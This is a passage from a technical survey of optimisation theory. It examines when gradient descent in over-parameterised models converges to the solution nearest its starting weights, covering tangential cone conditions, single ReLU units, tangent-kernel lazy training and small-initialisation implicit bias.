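If J loses rank at a solution, the gap can be of the same order as d, even when the starting point is arbitrarily close to S. For example, if the label of the product model is changed to 0, the solutions are the two axes, and J is zero at the origin, where they cross. From (1, 0.9), gradient flow ends at (0.436, 0), while the nearest solution is (1, 0), so the gap is 63% of d. Starting from (0.01, 0.009) makes every distance 100 times smaller, so the gap is still 63% of d. For starting points close to S but away from the origin, the gap is again small compared with d. From (1, 0.01), it is 0.5% of d.

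The PL condition rules out such crossings if the loss has two continuous derivatives. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) proved in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that such a loss satisfies the PL condition near a solution exactly when S is a smooth surface there and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to S. For the cross, the PL condition fails near the origin because the squared gradient divided by twice the loss is a² + b², which tends to zero there.

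This equivalence requires two continuous derivatives. The function a²b²/(a² + b²) has only one, and its minimisers form the same cross even though it satisfies the PL condition. Rebjock and Boumal show that J does not need rank n, as long as its rank is constant near S.

### When nonlinear training reaches the nearest solution exactly

Researchers in inverse problems had studied this question long before it arose for neural networks. Hanke, Neubauer and Scherzer (1995), in *A convergence analysis of the Landweber iteration for nonlinear ill-posed problems*, analysed the iteration

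θ_{k+1} = θ_k − J(θ_k)ᵀ(f(θ_k) − y),

which is gradient descent with step size 1, for problems scaled so that ‖J‖ ≤ 1. Their key assumption, the tangential cone condition, requires

‖f(θ′) − f(θ) − J(θ)(θ′ − θ)‖ ≤ c ‖f(θ′) − f(θ)‖, with c < ½,

for all θ and θ′ in a ball around the start. The left side is the error of the linear approximation. Smoothness alone would bound this error by the squared distance between the points. The condition is stricter, because it compares the error with the change in predictions, which may be zero even for distant points.

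If the ball is large enough to contain a solution, the iteration converges to one. With exact labels, the squared distance from the iterate to any solution in the relevant ball falls by at least (1 − 2c)‖r‖² at each step. The limit of ½ on c therefore ensures that the iteration never moves away from any of these solutions, a property that *Regularization of Inverse Problems* calls Fejér monotonicity. In particular, the endpoint gap is at most d.

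In *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2025) give a further condition under which the limit is the nearest solution θ\* itself. Every null direction of J(θ\*) must also be a null direction of J(θ) for all θ in a ball around θ\*.

Their book also shows that the tangential cone condition makes S flat inside the ball. If θ and θ′ are both solutions, the right side of the condition is zero, so J(θ)(θ′ − θ) = 0 and θ′ − θ lies in the null space of J(θ). Conversely, if J(θ)(θ′ − θ) = 0, the condition becomes ‖f(θ′) − f(θ)‖ ≤ c‖f(θ′) − f(θ)‖. Since c is less than 1, the predictions must be equal.

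Under both conditions, the argument from linear regression applies again. Every update is perpendicular to the null directions of J(θ\*), and so is θ\* − θ₀, so the difference θ∞ − θ\* is too. But θ∞ − θ\* is also a null direction, because both points are solutions, so it must be zero.

Generalised linear models, with predictions φ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩), satisfy the null-direction condition wherever the slope of φ is positive. They satisfy the tangential cone condition in any ball where the slopes of φ differ by less than a factor of 1.5. For these models, the theorem gives a local version of the exact result for linear regression.

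The prediction b/a shows why the tangential cone condition is not enough by itself. The error of the prediction's linear approximation is |1 − a′/a| times the change in predictions, so the condition holds with c = 0.23 in a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0). But the null direction of J is (a, b), which turns as the parameters move. With label 0.05, gradient flow from (1, 0) ends 2.5% of d away from the nearest solution.

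The product model with label 1 fails the tangential cone condition in every ball around a solution, because its solution set is curved. Many physical models satisfy the condition. For example, *Identifying Processes Governing Damage Evolution in Quasi-Static Elasticity Part I* (2021) proves that it holds for the problem of inferring how damage develops in an elastic material.

With noisy labels, the discrepancy principle stops training early, when the misfit falls to τ times the noise level. The theory requires τ to exceed 2(1 + c)/(1 − 2c), which is 2.75 for c = 0.1 and 5 for c = 0.25. Under the same null-direction condition, the stopped iterates converge to θ\* as the noise goes to zero. *A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration* (2022) notes that c is usually unknown, even for problems where the condition involving c has been proved.

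## ReLU units and other cases where the nearest solution is missed

For a single unit with a strictly increasing activation, gradient flow that reaches zero loss ends at the nearest solution. A ReLU unit with weight vector w predicts max(0, ⟨x, w⟩) for an input x, which is zero wherever ⟨x, w⟩ is negative. Because the prediction is constant there, gradient flow can miss the nearest solution. We can bound how badly it misses with a short argument that does not use α or β.

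### When training never moves away from any solution

Suppose that training never increases the distance from θ to any member of S. For gradient flow, this holds if

⟨∇L(θ), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ 0

for every solution θ′ and every θ on the path. The distance to the nearest solution θ\* starts at d, so it is at most d at the end. The endpoint gap is therefore at most d, and by the triangle inequality the distance ratio is at most 2. Convex losses satisfy the condition, so the argument recovers the bound for convex losses that Paik and colleagues proved.

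If S is also flat and extends without limit in every direction along itself, the endpoint must be θ\* exactly. To see this, let g be the endpoint gap and suppose it is positive. Let u be the unit vector pointing from θ\* to θ∞. Then θ\* + su is a solution for every number s, positive or negative. Its distance from θ∞ is |g − s|. Its squared distance from θ₀ is d² + s², because the segment from θ₀ to θ\* meets S at a right angle. Since training did not increase the distance to this solution,

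(g − s)² ≤ d² + s², or g² − 2gs ≤ d².

A large negative s violates this inequality, so g must be zero.

The proof uses solutions far from θ\*, on the side away from the endpoint. If S extends only a distance m in that direction, the smallest available s is −m, and the argument gives g² + 2gm ≤ d². When m = 0, this bound allows a gap g as large as d.

### A single ReLU unit

Vardi and Shamir showed that a single ReLU unit satisfies the distance condition whenever a perfect fit exists. For a solution w′, the inner product ⟨∇L(w), w − w′⟩ is a sum with one term per data point. Each term is the slope of the activation at ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ times

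(σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩) − σ(⟨xᵢ, w′⟩)) · (⟨xᵢ, w⟩ − ⟨xᵢ, w′⟩),

where σ is the ReLU function. Since σ never decreases, the two factors never have opposite signs, and the slope is never negative. The distance ratio is therefore at most 2 if gradient flow reaches zero loss. The proof works for any activation that never decreases.

The same bound holds for gradient descent with step sizes up to 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. Call a data point active when ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ is positive. The inner product above is at least the sum of squared errors over the active points, which is at least ‖∇L‖²/λmax. A step size of at most 2/λmax therefore can't increase the distance to any solution.

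Whether gradient descent ends exactly at the nearest solution depends on the labels. A positive label yᵢ requires the linear equation ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ = yᵢ to hold. If all labels are positive, S is an affine subspace, and a run that reaches zero loss ends at θ\*. A label of zero requires only ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ ≤ 0, so S can have a boundary in one direction and extend without limit in the other.

### Three data points

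Vardi and Shamir gave an example with three weights, all initialised at zero. The inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), where γ ≥ 0 is adjustable, and the labels are 16, 18 and 0. The first two labels force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third requires w₃ ≤ 1 if γ is positive and does not constrain w₃ if γ is zero. The solution nearest the origin is (5, −1, 0) for every γ, at distance √26 ≈ 5.10.

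| γ | Third weight at the endpoint | Distance ratio | Gap as a share of d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.035 to −0.045 | about 1.00003 | 0.7–0.9% |
| 2 | −0.10 to −0.12 | 1.0002–1.0003 | 2.0–2.4% |
| 5 | −0.20 to −0.22 | 1.0008–1.0009 | 3.9–4.3% |

The deviation comes from the third data point, which the unit fits perfectly both at the start and at the end. Although w₂ has to finish at −1, gradient flow raises it at first, because that helps fit the other two labels. This makes the third prediction positive, and the resulting error pushes w₂ and w₃ down together. Later, as w₂ falls towards −1, the unit becomes inactive on the third input, and w₃ stays at the negative value it has reached.

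In this dataset, the miss is small. As γ tends to infinity, the third weight tends to about −0.23, which gives a distance ratio of 1.001 and a gap of 4.5% of d. S extends a distance of 1 behind θ\*, so the general argument only shows that the gap is at most 4.2, about 18 times the largest gap that occurs.

### No fixed preference explains the endpoints

No other useful measure of distance makes gradient flow find the closest solution for every dataset. Vardi and Shamir proved that if gradient flow from zero always ends at a solution with the smallest value of some function R(w) among all solutions, whatever the dataset, then R must be constant, except possibly at w = 0.

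In the proof, the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 solve the problem for every γ, but the endpoint changes with γ. So R must take its minimum over this half-line at both (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −c), where c ≈ 0.04 comes from the run with γ = 1. Rotating all the inputs rotates the endpoint with them, and multiplying the labels by a positive number multiplies the endpoint by the same number. Therefore, R does not change when any nonzero w moves a distance c‖w‖/√26 at a right angle to itself.

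Two nearby vectors of the same length can reach a common third vector by such moves, so R has the same value for both and therefore depends only on the length of w. R(w) is the minimum over the half-line that starts at w in the direction of the move. That half-line contains vectors of every greater length, so R can't fall as the length grows. R can't rise either, because each move makes w about 0.003% longer, and R therefore takes the same value again at ever greater lengths.

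The theorem rules out only functions that depend on the weights and not on the data. If the function may also depend on the data, one always exists, such as the function that equals 0 at the endpoint of gradient flow and 1 elsewhere, but this example explains nothing. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for a function that depends on the data in some simple way, or accepting an approximate description such as their factor of 2.

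They found similar behaviour in a unit with a trainable output weight v, which predicts v·max(0, ⟨x, w⟩). Gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant, so from a tiny start it ends with v close to ‖w‖. In simulations, runs with γ = 0 and γ = 5 again ended at different solutions, even as they reduced the starting value of v from 1 to 0.00001. Assuming that this difference remains as the starting value approaches zero, they proved that a function of the weights can express the balance between v and ‖w‖ but no other preference among solutions.

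### Whether the factor of 2 can occur

The ratio never equals 2. The squared distance to any solution falls at a rate of at least twice the sum of the squared errors of the active points, and any run that moves has at least one active point with nonzero error. The endpoint gap is therefore strictly less than d.

The ratio can, however, come as close to 2 as one likes. Take a unit with two weights (a, b), start it at (1, 0) and give every data point the label zero. An active input pushes the weights straight towards the line where its inner product with them is zero, and stops pushing once they have crossed it. Let the inputs be

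(1, −1), 0.01 · (1, 0), 0.0001 · (1, 1) and 0.000001 · (0, 1).

Each input pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to its squared length, so each input acts almost alone until it is fitted. The weights start at (1, 0) and move to approximately (0.5, 0.5), then (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0.25) and finally (−0.25, 0). The solutions are the points with a ≤ b ≤ 0. The nearest one to the start is the origin, at distance 1, but training goes around it and ends at distance 1.25.

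Using more inputs, with their lines spread evenly over 180°, makes the detour smoother. With k inputs, each move multiplies the weight vector's length by cos(π/k). If each input is much shorter than the one before, the ratio approaches 1 + cosᵏ(π/k).

| Number of data points k | Distance ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.995 |

This model has fewer weights than data points, but adding a weight for each data point, with an input that is nonzero only for that point, makes it over-parameterised. If the added inputs are small enough, the ratio barely changes.

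Real datasets are unlikely to look like this. Even with four points, the last move is about a trillion times slower than the first. But the example shows that 2 is the best possible bound on the distance ratio for ReLU units. It is also the best possible bound for smooth convex losses, because with all labels zero the loss is ½ Σ max(0, ⟨xᵢ, w⟩)², which is smooth and convex.

### Other convex losses

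Researchers had already found convex losses for which gradient methods miss the nearest minimiser. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, credit Suggala and colleagues (2018) with an example for gradient flow and construct their own for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Their example is a smooth convex function whose minimisers form a plateau, and gradient descent started from zero does not converge to the closest point of that plateau.

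Dauber and colleagues then asked whether some penalty other than Euclidean distance could describe where training ends. A penalty r does this if training always ends, at least approximately, at a point where no other point has both lower loss and lower r. They proved that no single reasonable penalty does this for all problems. A reasonable penalty varies away from the origin, and no point with a high penalty has arbitrarily close neighbours with much lower ones.

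The penalty might differ from problem to problem, so they let it depend on the distribution that generates the data, though not on the particular sample. Even then, they constructed a problem with about as many parameters as examples for which no strongly convex penalty, including the squared distance from the starting point, works.

In another of their problems, an enormous set of solutions has the same training loss and the same penalty, for any r. Stochastic gradient descent ends at what looks like an arbitrary member of this set. An arbitrary member would not in general predict new data well, but a standard theorem guarantees that the solution stochastic gradient descent finds on these problems does. Its success there can't come from a preference for near solutions, or for any others that a penalty singles out. These problems are worst-case constructions, so they leave open whether closeness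 helps on ordinary data.

### Orthogonal inputs

In the three-point example, gradient flow missed the nearest solution because fitting two data points temporarily disturbed the prediction for another. This cannot happen when the inputs are orthogonal, because each inner product uᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ of a single ReLU unit then changes independently, so correcting one prediction leaves the others unchanged. If the label is positive and uᵢ starts positive, uᵢ moves to yᵢ. If the label is zero, a positive uᵢ falls to zero and a negative one stays where it is. These are the smallest changes that fit the labels, so gradient flow ends at the nearest solution.

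Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved a much harder result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in which both layers train. The network predicts Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩). They assume that:

- The inputs are orthogonal and have length 1.
- No label is zero, and the squares of the positive labels do not add up to the same total as those of the negative labels.
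- Each unit starts with random weights of a common scale ε, and |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖.
- At the start, some unit with positive aⱼ responds to every input with a positive label, and some unit with negative aⱼ responds to every input with a negative label.

For small enough ε, gradient flow then converges to zero loss. As ε tends to zero, the endpoint tends to a perfect fit with the smallest possible parameter norm, which is a solution nearest the origin. The starting point also tends to the origin, so the distance ratio tends to 1.

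Early in training the parameters barely grow, but the units turn towards a few directions. The units that point towards the positively labelled inputs then grow until they fit all the positive labels. Another group then does the same for the negative labels. The network is now close to a smallest-norm fit, and a local PL inequality ensures that it reaches zero loss. The general guarantee of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi doesn't cover such a run because the Jacobian is zero at the origin.

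Suppose three orthogonal inputs have labels 3, 4 and −1. A network with one unit per data point, each balanced between its two layers, has a squared parameter norm of 2 · (3 + 4 + 1) = 16. If one unit fits both positive labels, the squared norm falls to 2 · (√(3² + 4²) + 1) = 12, the smallest possible for any fit. From very small initial weights, gradient flow ends close to a fit with squared norm 12.

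The condition on the starting units is hard to meet when there are many positively labelled inputs. With orthogonal inputs and normally distributed weights, a unit responds to all n₊ positively labelled inputs and has a positive aⱼ with probability 2^−(n₊+1). For 10 such inputs this is 1 in 2,048, and for 100 no practical width makes such a unit likely. Boursier and colleagues note that the condition holds with certainty only as the width goes to infinity. They expect the preference for small norms to extend beyond orthogonal inputs, with exceptions such as Vardi and Shamir's example.

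### Random inputs in high dimension

Random vectors with many independent components are nearly orthogonal, which makes them a more realistic test. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed gradient descent with such inputs for one ReLU unit, and for a model that subtracts one ReLU unit from another. Only the weights inside the units train. Their main results require the following:

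- **Labels.** The labels may be arbitrary, but all their absolute values must lie between two positive constants, y_min and y_max.
- **Dimension.** If all input components are independent with equal variance, the dimension must be at least a large constant times n²(y_max/y_min)². For other inputs, two measures of effective dimension replace the dimension, and they must exceed multiples of n² and n^1.5.
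- **Start.** Every unit must give every training input a positive output, at most a small fraction of y_min.
- **Step size.** It must lie between two constant multiples of 1/‖λ‖₁. Here ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which equals the average squared length of an input.

A single unit can't output negative numbers, so the best it can do for a negative label is to predict zero. With high probability, gradient descent does this and fits every positive label exactly. After the first step, it behaves like linear regression on the positively labelled points alone. Lai and colleagues compare the endpoint with w\*, the smallest weight vector that also reaches the lowest possible loss. The distance between the two satisfies

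c₁ y_min √(n₋/‖λ‖₁) ≤ ‖w∞ − w\*‖ ≤ c₂ y_max √(n₋/‖λ‖₁),

where n₋ is the number of negative labels and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The two-unit model can fit every label, and each of its units satisfies the same kind of bound. If all the labels are positive, the single unit ends exactly at w\*.

Gradient descent doesn't end proportionally closer to w\* as the dimension grows. Lai and colleagues conclude that it ends very close to w\* in high dimensions, because ‖λ‖₁ grows with the dimension, but the length of w\* shrinks at the same rate as the gap. Fitting n₊ positive labels with nearly orthogonal inputs of squared length ‖λ‖₁ takes a weight vector of length about √(n₊/‖λ‖₁) times the typical label, so the gap relative to the length of w\* is of order √(n₋/n₊) in any dimension.

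The proof traces the gap to the first step of training, and exactly orthogonal inputs of squared length ‖λ‖₁ make the effect easy to calculate. At the start, every prediction is slightly positive. For a label of −1, the first step pushes the inner product ⟨x, w⟩ past zero, to about −η‖λ‖₁. The input is then inactive, so nothing moves the inner product back to zero, where it would be for w\*. The relative gap is

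η‖λ‖₁ · ‖y₋‖/‖y₊‖,

where y₊ and y₋ are the vectors of positive and negative labels. Take η‖λ‖₁ = ½, with five labels of 1, five of −1, and 2,000 input components of variance 1. Then w\* has length 0.05 and the gap is 0.025. With 200,000 components, both are ten times smaller, and the gap is still half the length of w\*.

So for orthogonal inputs, the gap comes from the step size and disappears under gradient flow. This does not conflict with the lower bound of Lai and colleagues, because they exclude very small steps. Large steps can also take the single unit beyond the factor-of-2 bound Vardi and Shamir proved for gradient flow that reaches zero loss. With 99 labels of −1 for every label of 1, and again η‖λ‖₁ = ½, the endpoint is about five times as far from the origin as w\*.

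### Starts that never reach a global optimum

All of these comparisons assume that training finds a global optimum, which can fail for ReLU units. If a point with a positive label starts out inactive, its error contributes nothing to the gradient, so only the other data points can make it active. Lai and colleagues proved that this may never happen with two inputs that have positive labels, similar lengths and an obtuse angle between them. If ⟨x₁, w⟩ starts at −δ and ⟨x₂, w⟩ at δ for a small δ, gradient descent fits x₂ while x₁ stays inactive forever.

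This is why their theorems assume that every training input is active at the start. For a single unit with random starting weights and orthogonal inputs, each input is active with probability one half, so the chance that 10 positively labelled inputs are all active is 1 in 1,024. In one of their simulations, the two-unit model, trained from random starting weights on 10 data points in 2,000 dimensions, did not reach a global optimum.

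In another simulation, a single unit was trained on 10 data points in only 50 dimensions. Gradient descent ended at a smallest-norm fit to a subset of the points, with negative labels counted as zero. The subset depended on the random start.

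## Networks, where width and starting scale decide

A single ReLU unit may never fit a data point on which it starts out inactive. In a layer of many units with random starting weights, about half the units are active on any given input, so every data point can influence training. With the usual scaling, the Jacobian of a wide enough layer also barely changes during training, and the general guarantee for nonlinear models is strongest when this is true. Small starting weights can lead the same model to a very different perfect fit.

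### The tangent kernel

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, or neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, ⟨wᵣ, x⟩).

The inputs have length 1. Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random. Training adjusts only the hidden weights wᵣ, which start as independent standard normal numbers.

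The gradient of the prediction for xᵢ with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m if unit r is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. The n-by-n matrix H = JJᵀ therefore has the entries

Hᵢⱼ = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ · (the fraction of units that are active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

The eigenvalues of H are the squares of the singular values of J. As m grows, the fraction at a random start tends to a probability that depends only on the angle between the two inputs, and H tends to a fixed matrix H∞ with the entries

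H∞ᵢⱼ = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ (π − arccos⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / (2π).

The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs, and H contains the kernel's values on the training inputs. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H∞ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. λ₀ is ½ for perpendicular inputs and 0.018 for two inputs 0.1 radians (about 6°) apart.

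### How far each neuron moves

The gradient for one neuron adds up n inputs of length 1, each weighted by its error and divided by √m. A step of size η therefore moves the neuron by at most η√n‖r‖/√m. Du and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide network, and with small enough steps, the squared misfit shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηλ₀/2 per step. The moves then form a geometric series, and no neuron ever gets further from its start than

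4√n ‖r₀‖ / (√m λ₀).

Squaring this bound and summing over all m neurons cancels the m, so the whole parameter vector moves at most 4√n‖r₀‖/λ₀, however wide the network is. The length of the starting weight vector, in contrast, grows like √m.

For example, with 100 perpendicular inputs of 100 features each and labels of ±1, the random starting predictions have variance ½, so the misfit is typically √150 ≈ 12.2. The bound on each neuron's movement is 0.98 with a million units, about a tenth of the neuron's starting length of 10, and 0.098 with a hundred million units. The full weight vector has a starting length of 10,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and the bound on its total movement is 980 in both.

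Small moves matter because H changes only when a unit switches between active and inactive on some input. If a neuron moves at most R, this requires |⟨wᵣ, xᵢ⟩| < R at the start, which has a probability of at most about 0.8R. To keep the smallest eigenvalue of H above λ₀/2 with probability 1 − δ, the proof needs an R of order δλ₀/n². The movement bound stays below this R if

m ≥ C n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

for some constant C. In the example with 100 inputs and δ = 0.1, the constants in the proof for gradient flow lead to several times 10¹⁷ units. The requirement is so large because the proof adds up the worst-case changes of all n² entries of H. Du and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. As they widened the network, the loss fell faster, fewer units switched, and the largest distance moved by any neuron shrank.

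### The distance in closed form

If J stays close to its starting value, training is nearly linear regression with J(θ₀) in place of the data matrix X. The formula for the endpoint of linear regression then applies:

θ∞ ≈ θ₀ + JᵀH⁻¹(y − f(θ₀)).

The length of this move is √(r₀ᵀH⁻¹r₀). In the example with 100 perpendicular inputs it is √(2 · 150) ≈ 17.3, so the bound of 980 is more than 50 times too large.

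Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a precise version for the same ReLU network. They made the starting weights small, so that the first predictions are close to zero and r₀ is close to −y. The total movement is then at most

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y)

plus error terms. These vanish if the starting scale goes to zero while the width grows fast enough. The proof compares the real run with a run of the linearised network, whose steps add up to exactly JᵀH⁻¹y.

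The distance depends strongly on the labels. If the labels are a·⟨u, x⟩ᵖ for some vector u, with p equal to 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues bound the distance by 3p|a|‖u‖ᵖ. So if the labels are a linear function with a coefficient vector of length 1, the weights move at most 3, for any number of data points. By contrast, for random labels of ±1, the average of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of H∞, which is at least 2n because the eigenvalues add up to n/2. The typical distance is therefore at least about √(2n), which is about 141 for 10,000 data points.

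Arora and colleagues found that in two-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), the true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors of H∞ with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. They also bounded the error on new inputs by √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n) plus a small term.

In this limit, the perfect fit nearest to θ₀ is also the one whose difference from the starting function has the smallest kernel norm. This is because moving the parameters of the linearised network by v changes its prediction for x by ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), v⟩, and the kernel norm of such a change is the length of the shortest v that produces it. If the starting predictions are zero, training therefore ends at the minimum-norm kernel fit.

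### Width is neither necessary nor sufficient

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that lazy training, in which J barely changes, results from the scale of the model's output. Their criterion is that

‖r₀‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖²

should be much smaller than 1, where D²f is the second derivative of the predictions at the start. The check at the starting point, σ₀² ≥ 16L‖r₀‖, compares the same kinds of quantities but uses the smallest singular value of J instead of the largest.

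Suppose a smooth model's initial predictions are zero and J has full rank at the starting point. Multiplying the output by a number c multiplies both J and L by c and leaves r₀ unchanged, so L‖r₀‖/σ₀² shrinks like 1/c. A large enough c therefore makes any such model satisfy the check, even one with only n parameters. In the product model, replacing the prediction ab with c·ab and starting at (1, 0) satisfies it for c ≥ 16. Chizat and colleagues proved that the distance moved shrinks like 1/c, while the deviation from the linearised path is at most of order log(c)/c². The explicit bound on the endpoint gap also shrinks like 1/c relative to d, so training ends at the nearest solution in the limit of large c.

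A wide network with one hidden layer is lazy if the factor in front of the sum is 1/√m, as in the network that Du and colleagues studied, but not if it is 1/m. With 1/m, each row of J has a length of order 1/√m, so changing the predictions by a fixed amount takes a total movement of order √m, and the typical neuron moves a distance that doesn't shrink with width.

To test whether image classifiers work in the lazy regime, Chizat and colleagues widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and ResNet-18 by a factor of 7, and trained each on CIFAR-10 with c = 1 and with c = 10⁷.

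| Network | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, linearised | Training accuracy, linearised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The linearised networks did not fit the training images, although they had far more parameters than equations. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the poor conditioning of the linearised problem. Gradient descent would eventually reach the nearest solution for such networks, but not within a practical number of steps. The standard networks fitted more than 99% of the training images, and a theory of lazy training does not describe them.

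### How much width the proofs need

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi have a result that needs no width at all, at the price of a limit on the data. They take one hidden layer with fixed output weights v of length 1 and an activation whose slope lies between two positive constants γ and Γ and whose second derivative is bounded. There may be at most as many data points as input features, and the inputs must be linearly independent. For this network,

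JJᵀ = Σᵣ vᵣ² Dᵣ XXᵀ Dᵣ,

where the diagonal matrix Dᵣ contains the slopes of unit r on the n inputs. The squares vᵣ² add up to 1, so at every setting of the weights the singular values of J lie between γσ_min(X) and Γσ_max(X). The general guarantee then holds from any start and for any number of hidden units. With small steps, the distance ratio is at most Γ/γ times the condition number of X. For perpendicular inputs of equal length and slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, that is 3.

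The limit on the data means that the theorem covers at most 3,072 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, because each image has 3,072 input features. Linear regression could fit every label in a dataset that small without a hidden layer. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe a "huge gap" between their result and practice, where a total of order n weights seems to be enough.

Without this limit, the proofs need wide networks. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lists how the requirement grows with the number of data points, n. It is n⁶ in the theorem of Du and colleagues and n² in later work on networks with one hidden layer. One proof for deep ReLU networks needs n⁸ times the twelfth power of the depth. Song and colleagues lowered the requirement to about n^1.5 parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for a smooth activation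 with both layers training. If the inputs have at least about √n features, a width of order n is enough. For 1,000 data points, ignoring constants, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, n² is a million, and n^1.5 is about 32,000.

The proof by Song and colleagues holds even if the smallest singular value of J halves, so J need not stay nearly constant. It is less informative about where training ends, because its bound on the distance ratio is of order (β/α)², as is Liu and colleagues' bound.

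### Outside lazy training

Two results from 2026 drop the requirement that the parameters stay near their starting values. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers networks built from smooth blocks, including a standard form of the transformer. Only one block has to be wide, with more units than the number of data points times the output dimension. For 1,000 data points and 100 outputs, that means more than 100,000 units.

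Wang's proof relies on the predictions being analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. If J has full rank at any one point, it has full rank everywhere except on a set of volume zero. After an arbitrarily small adjustment to the scale of the blocks, gradient descent from almost every start never lands on this set. The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is therefore positive at every step, and the loss keeps falling until the gradient is as small as a chosen tolerance.

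But the eigenvalue can shrink towards zero during the run, so there may be no single α for the whole path and no bound of the form ‖r₀‖/α on the path's length. Wang proves that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, which need not be a global optimum. The iterates also stay inside a ball around some stationary point. For standard starting weights, however, the estimated radius is of the same order as the length of the starting weight vector, so it does not imply that the endpoint is unusually close to the start.

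Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, analyse infinitely wide models with the 1/m scaling, such as networks with one hidden layer and single transformer attention layers. They represent the neurons as a probability distribution that changes during training. If this distribution converges, its limit is a global optimum under certain conditions, including that the starting distribution covers the whole parameter space.

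The proof is by contradiction. If the limit were not optimal, there would be a region in which the output weights grow forever. Some neurons start there, so the average squared weight would grow without bound, which contradicts convergence. The theorem does not establish that the distribution converges or compare the endpoint with the nearest solution. Petit and colleagues add that a general theory for finite networks with arbitrary starts and no special assumptions "remains elusive".

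### Small starting weights

A simpler model allows an exact answer for every starting scale. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, took linear regression with predictions ⟨b, x⟩ and wrote each coefficient as a difference of squares:

bᵢ = w₊,ᵢ² − w₋,ᵢ².

Training adjusts the weights w₊ and w₋, which all start at the same positive number s, so the starting coefficients are zero for every s. The model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but its predictions are not linear in its parameters.

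Gradient flow changes w₊,ᵢ at the rate 2w₊,ᵢgᵢ and w₋,ᵢ at the rate −2w₋,ᵢgᵢ, where g = −Xᵀr. Let Gᵢ be the integral of gᵢ over the whole run. At the end, w₊,ᵢ is s·exp(2Gᵢ) and w₋,ᵢ is s·exp(−2Gᵢ), so

bᵢ = 2s² sinh(4Gᵢ).

The vector G is a combination of data rows, because g is one at every moment. Woodworth and colleagues deduce that if the run reaches zero loss, it ends at the perfect fit that minimises

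Q(b) = s² Σᵢ q(bᵢ/s²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The derivative of Q with respect to bᵢ is arcsinh(bᵢ/(2s²)), which equals 4Gᵢ at the endpoint, so the gradient of Q there is a combination of data rows. Because Q is convex, this is exactly the condition for the endpoint to minimise Q among the perfect fits.

For large s, every bᵢ/s² is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, and gradient flow finds the fit with the smallest ℓ₂ (Euclidean) norm. This is the model's lazy regime. For small s, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, and gradient flow tends to the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values |bᵢ|. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm favours fits in which many coefficients are zero. No kernel norm has this effect, so lazy training cannot produce the small-scale limit.

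### The nearest parameters give a different answer

Woodworth and colleagues compared this exact result with the guess that gradient flow picks the nearest parameters. Let R(b) be the smallest squared distance from the start to any weights that produce the coefficients b. The nearest solution minimises R among the perfect fits. A short calculation with Lagrange multipliers gives its weights as

w₊,ᵢ = s/(1 − λᵢ) and w₋,ᵢ = s/(1 + λᵢ),

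where λ is again a combination of data rows. Gradient flow keeps the product w₊,ᵢw₋,ᵢ equal to s², while at the nearest solution the product is s²/(1 − λᵢ²). The two points therefore differ unless every coefficient is zero.

Like Q, R changes from an ℓ₂ to an ℓ₁ preference as s falls, but much faster. For a coefficient of 1, R differs from the ℓ₁ norm by about 2s, which is 2% at s = 0.01. After division by log(1/s²), Q differs from the ℓ₁ norm by about 1/log(1/s²), which is 11% at s = 0.01 and still 5% at s = 0.0001.

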